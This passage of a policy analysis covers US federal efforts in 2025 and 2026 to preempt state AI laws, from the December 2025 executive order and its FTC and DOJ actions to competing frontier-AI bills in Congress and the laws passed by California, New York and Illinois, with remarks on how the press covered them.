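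The FCC route depends on the Communications Act of 1934. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told StateScoop in July that the act covers things such as telephone lines and airwaves, not AI, so it gives the FCC no power to preempt state AI laws. That point is sound, though Venzke went too far in adding that the agency has no jurisdiction over television programming, since it has fined broadcasters for indecency. On December 17, nearly two dozen attorneys general, including two Republicans, warned the FCC that courts would strike down a claim of such power, according to Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*.

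The FTC has a firmer legal basis, because Section 5 of the FTC Act already bans deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. It said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models", and that federal law impliedly preempts such a law where the two conflict.

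Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains the reasoning. Users expect an AI system to pursue their goals as accurately as it can. A developer that fears liability under state law may adjust the system's answers to reduce unequal outcomes between groups. If the developer does not tell users, it may be deceiving them, and wanting to obey a state law is no defense.

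The argument is weakest where it assumes that a company stays silent about changing its tool. Suppose a company adjusts a hiring tool so that it does not unfairly reject older applicants in Colorado, and discloses this prominently to every employer that buys it. The FTC accepts that truthful and prominent disclosure can avoid liability, so a company could usually obey both Colorado and the FTC. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC might still argue that such state laws obstruct the purpose of federal law by pushing companies toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. That is possible, but a court would have to find a conflict even though the state law requires no deception. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the FTC that its suggestion that companies could break federal law by complying with state AI laws was untrue.

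The theory barely touches SB 53, which makes companies disclose their safety practices and does not tell them to change what a model says.

### The case for the order and the objections

At the signing, Trump argued that companies needed "a central source of approval" and could not go to "California, New York and various other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He also spoke of "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to IAPP. But neither SB 53 nor Colorado's law required companies to get approval before releasing a product, and the order created no federal office to grant it.

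The order's text relies on the better argument, already familiar by then, that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on startups. That argument applies more to Colorado's law than to SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Hall's objection that preemption belongs to Congress is persuasive when an agency claims a power that no statute gives it. The objection is weaker against the task force, because the Justice Department can always ask a court whether a state law is constitutional.

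Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, wrote on X in November that taking away states' power to regulate AI would be "a subsidy to Big Tech" and "federal government overreach". He was attacking the proposed ban in Congress, and his argument applies less well to lawsuits, which can remove only the laws that a judge finds invalid. Newsom condemned the executive order. California had the most at stake, because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The signed order no longer mentioned SB 53, but Trump named California, Illinois and New York at the ceremony when he complained of "hostile actors".

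State lawmakers of both parties said they would keep passing AI laws, according to *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them* (2025), a Stateline article in Route Fifty.

### What the order has produced

The Justice Department met its deadline by setting up the AI Litigation Task Force with a memo dated January 9, 2026, which it pointed out to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Most of the other actions were late. The Commerce Department's list, its BEAD notice and the FTC's statement were due on March 11, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that agencies had still not delivered on three provisions due that day.

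The list would have shown which laws the administration considered worst. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, had written to the commerce secretary in February to complain about their own states' laws (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reported that Commerce had published neither the list nor the BEAD notice. The FCC's 90 days begin only when the list comes out, so the delay also held up the FCC's work.

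The broadband delay affected every state, including those with no AI law that drew objections in Washington. The official in charge of BEAD said in March that the agency needed more time to study comments. In a June 11 letter released by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), members of Congress complained that states still lacked the basic guidance they needed to plan for the leftover money.

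The order's clearest result came in Colorado. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9 to block the state's algorithmic discrimination law. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely. The Washington Legal Foundation called this the task force's first win.

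It was a win in practice but is weak evidence for the administration's legal theories. Colorado had already agreed to a pause and gave up little by doing so, because the law had not yet taken effect, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) noted in March. The state's lawmakers then replaced the law with a narrower one. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) described the original rules as "already repealed" by the time the FTC made them its main example. The FTC also objects to the revised law, because developers could still be liable for discrimination caused by their customers.

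Federal pressure probably sped up Colorado's retreat, but it wasn't the only cause. The state had already postponed the law in 2025, and Polis had wanted changes from the start.

In August the Justice Department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party to the case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The ban was an awkward target, since the order is aimed at laws that bias or slow AI development, and few people would defend these tools on either ground. In November the department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement against misuse of AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task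 force to police AI misuse* (2026).

The order may have had more influence on bills that never passed. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported in March that Republican lawmakers in several states wanted AI safety laws but feared angering the White House. Brennen thought federal efforts may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws in 2026 without dramatically reducing the number of laws passed, though the midyear count was not final. California kept SB 53, and neither xAI case concerned that law.

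## The White House framework and the bills of 2026

The December 2025 order told White House officials to recommend a bill to Congress. On March 20, 2026, they published the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four pages of bullet points. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the framework was not tied to a specific bill and did not resolve the old disputes over child safety and state law.

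FedScoop reported the release the same day and called it a "six-item framework". The document has seven areas, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* confirms. FedScoop left out education and workforce training. The omission matters little because the White House wanted only programs and studies in that area. Digital Policy Alert's *White House released National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* also counted six, and both outlets may have relied on the White House's announcement.

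FedScoop also wrote that Cruz's 2025 measure would have "banned states' abilities to pass AI laws for 10 years". But both the House text and Cruz's version targeted enforcement, so states could have kept passing AI laws and enforced them once the pause ended.

More seriously, FedScoop never explained in the article which state laws the White House wanted to spare. It quoted only the White House, so readers also got no objections from the states.

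### Which state laws the framework would override

The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", with no end date for the preemption. Under its framework, states could not regulate AI development at all, because the White House considers it inherently interstate and tied to national security. They also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that is lawful without AI, or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

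States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. They would also keep zoning power over data centers and control of their own agencies' use of AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's similar law would be preempted because they regulate how companies develop frontier models. Tennessee would probably lose the part of its ELVIS Act aimed at the makers of voice-cloning tools. The outcome is less clear for a new Connecticut law that, according to Fortune (2026), requires employers to tell job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system. Hiring is lawful without AI, so the law would survive only if a court found the burden of a short notice reasonable.

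The framework is least clear on child safety. The December order exempted child-safety laws from the preemption it recommended, but the framework spares "generally applicable" laws that protect children. That clearly includes a ban on child sexual abuse material but may not include a law written only for chatbots.

In exchange, the White House wanted age checks on AI services likely to attract minors, and wanted those services to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It proposed no comparable duties for frontier developers and opposed a new federal AI regulator. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomed the plan on economic and geopolitical grounds. Technology companies and venture capitalists also praised it, but Bloomberg Government found that lawmakers in the states with the strictest laws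 were critical. The lawmakers had the stronger case on frontier safety, because their states would have given up working rules and received nothing in return.

### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some narrow bills made progress. In January the Senate passed one that would let victims of fake explicit images sue the people who make or share them, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills. The broader proposals did not get that far, and none had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

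| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Overrides "undue" burdens and all regulation of AI development, with no end date | Child-safety duties, but none for frontier developers | A recommendation to Congress |
| Blackburn's draft, March | Writes the December 2025 order into law | Departs from the framework on copyright and developers' liability | Not enacted |
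| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Public safety frameworks and incident reports from large frontier developers, plus audits | Sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Sets uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork | Risk frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size | Introduced, with a revised text promised |
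| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Overrides state AI laws, with no public text to show how many or for how long | Duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Talks had stalled by late September |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Overrides some state laws | Power to block a model if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk in court | Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption wording |

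Blackburn, who had helped sink the moratorium in 2025, published her own draft two days before the White House framework. FedScoop mentioned it in one sentence, as a bill to codify the December order. Codifying the order would address its main legal weakness, because Congress can give agencies powers that a president cannot. Alston & Bird found that her draft generally followed the White House's priorities but would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Her support for preemption was less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2025 she had wanted federal protections in place before Congress blocked state laws, and her draft combined the two.

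### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

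For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people use and deploy one. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection. The office also listed AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

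FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* opened with a different part of the draft, which would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI systems. FedScoop got to preemption in the ninth paragraph and said it covered "frontier AI models". This description was too narrow, because AB 2013 reaches well beyond frontier models. FedScoop also left out the three-year limit, which made the preemption sound permanent.

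The article quoted Trahan, Obernolte and a third sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, but no critics. Houchin said that fifty different state laws would hold American companies back in competition with China "while doing little to improve consumer protections". In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan gave a better reason for a bipartisan bill when they wrote that AI rules have to survive changes of Congress and president.

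Eric Null had said in 2025 that he might accept preemption in return for a good federal law, and this draft came closer to that trade than the moratorium had. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The trade was also uneven, because the preemption covered the development of any AI model while the main safety duties applied only to the largest frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor that states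 had set into a federal ceiling. His group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

On June 16 the group released a letter from state lawmakers, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published with its signatures. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) counted more than 200 signers from 42 states. The signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. StateScoop's article on the letter noted that 51 of them had also signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium. The article quoted the letter at length but did not quote any sponsor of the bill.

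The lawmakers wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". StateScoop repeated this without comment, although FedScoop had reported twelve days earlier that the draft would require incident reporting. The claim is wrong about frontier safety but more accurate about discrimination. Route Fifty also reported the objection that the draft offered no protection against discrimination.

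If a state required employers to check a hiring tool for bias and required the tool's developer to test its training data for bias, the employers' duty would survive because it concerns use. The developer's duty would probably be unenforceable for three years because it concerns development, and no federal duty would replace it.

The signers also expected technology companies to use the provision in court against laws it was not meant to reach. That seems likely, because development can continue after release. A company that retrains a chatbot every week on its users' conversations, for example, could argue that a state rule on those conversations is a rule on development.

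House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, but still described the draft as the best chance yet for major federal action.

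On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, with Trahan among five cosponsors. Like the June draft, it called for audits, and it scaled developers' duties to their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focused on only a "handful of companies". Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

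### Blocking a dangerous model

The Senate negotiators went further than the House sponsors. According to Stan's summary of a Reuters report, the Senate draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered this the bill most likely to advance in 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September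 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

A power to block releases would protect people more than anything in SB 53, which lets companies release a model without approval. Whether the exchange would be fair to states depends on which of their laws the final text overrides. The federal duties would apply only to the most advanced models, so if the text also overrode state laws on chatbots or hiring, people would lose those protections and gain nothing comparable.

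Supporters of preemption think a federal law is of little use unless it overrides state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) responded to a framework that Maria Cantwell proposed in October. He argued that federal rules could help consumers and industry, but only if they replaced state rules, because a patchwork had proved costly and confusing for earlier digital technologies. His argument assumes that the state rules conflict, but those on frontier AI mostly do not.

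Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating its own confidential bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the Senate draft the company would have to go to court to lift a block. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain, because Anthropic's version would let the company release the model while a judge decided. Anthropic's bill also would not have required a license for the evaluators who test models. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

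### More attention to catastrophic risk

Arguments about catastrophic risk became much more common in Washington during 2026. In November 2025, the draft executive order had dismissed the basis of SB 53 as speculation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observed in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that frontier risks were still not a major focus of the March framework. By June, members of both parties had put a definition of catastrophic risk into a draft bill. By September, Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor a year earlier, was negotiating over biological and nuclear threats.

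State lawmakers opposing preemption changed their arguments less. Their June letter mentions cyber risks, but most of it concerns children, artists, data centers, discrimination and privacy, much like the 2025 objections. Neither FedScoop's article on the June draft nor StateScoop's on the letter uses the word "catastrophic", so their readers would have missed much of the shift.

### What the states did meanwhile

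Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), about a week after Trump signed his order. She had agreed with legislators to amend it so that developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York has already opened registration for large developers.

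The RAISE Act copies much of its text from SB 53. In February the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that developers were therefore not yet facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. California generally allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours, but a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

Illinois then went beyond both states. Its legislature passed SB 315 shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, and IAPP's *A view from DC* doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The governor signed the bill in July. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits add a real cost, but they do not conflict with the California or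 New York laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act would replace the Illinois law, but they also called for much the same kind of audits.

Other states passed laws on everyday uses of AI, though Fortune found that some Republican-led states held back. Connecticut, Washington and Utah required AI developers to embed data in images and video so that people can tell whether AI made or altered them. The June draft would probably have suspended those rules, because Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt part of a similar California law on watermarks. Connecticut's requirement to notify job applicants would have survived because it regulates how AI is used.
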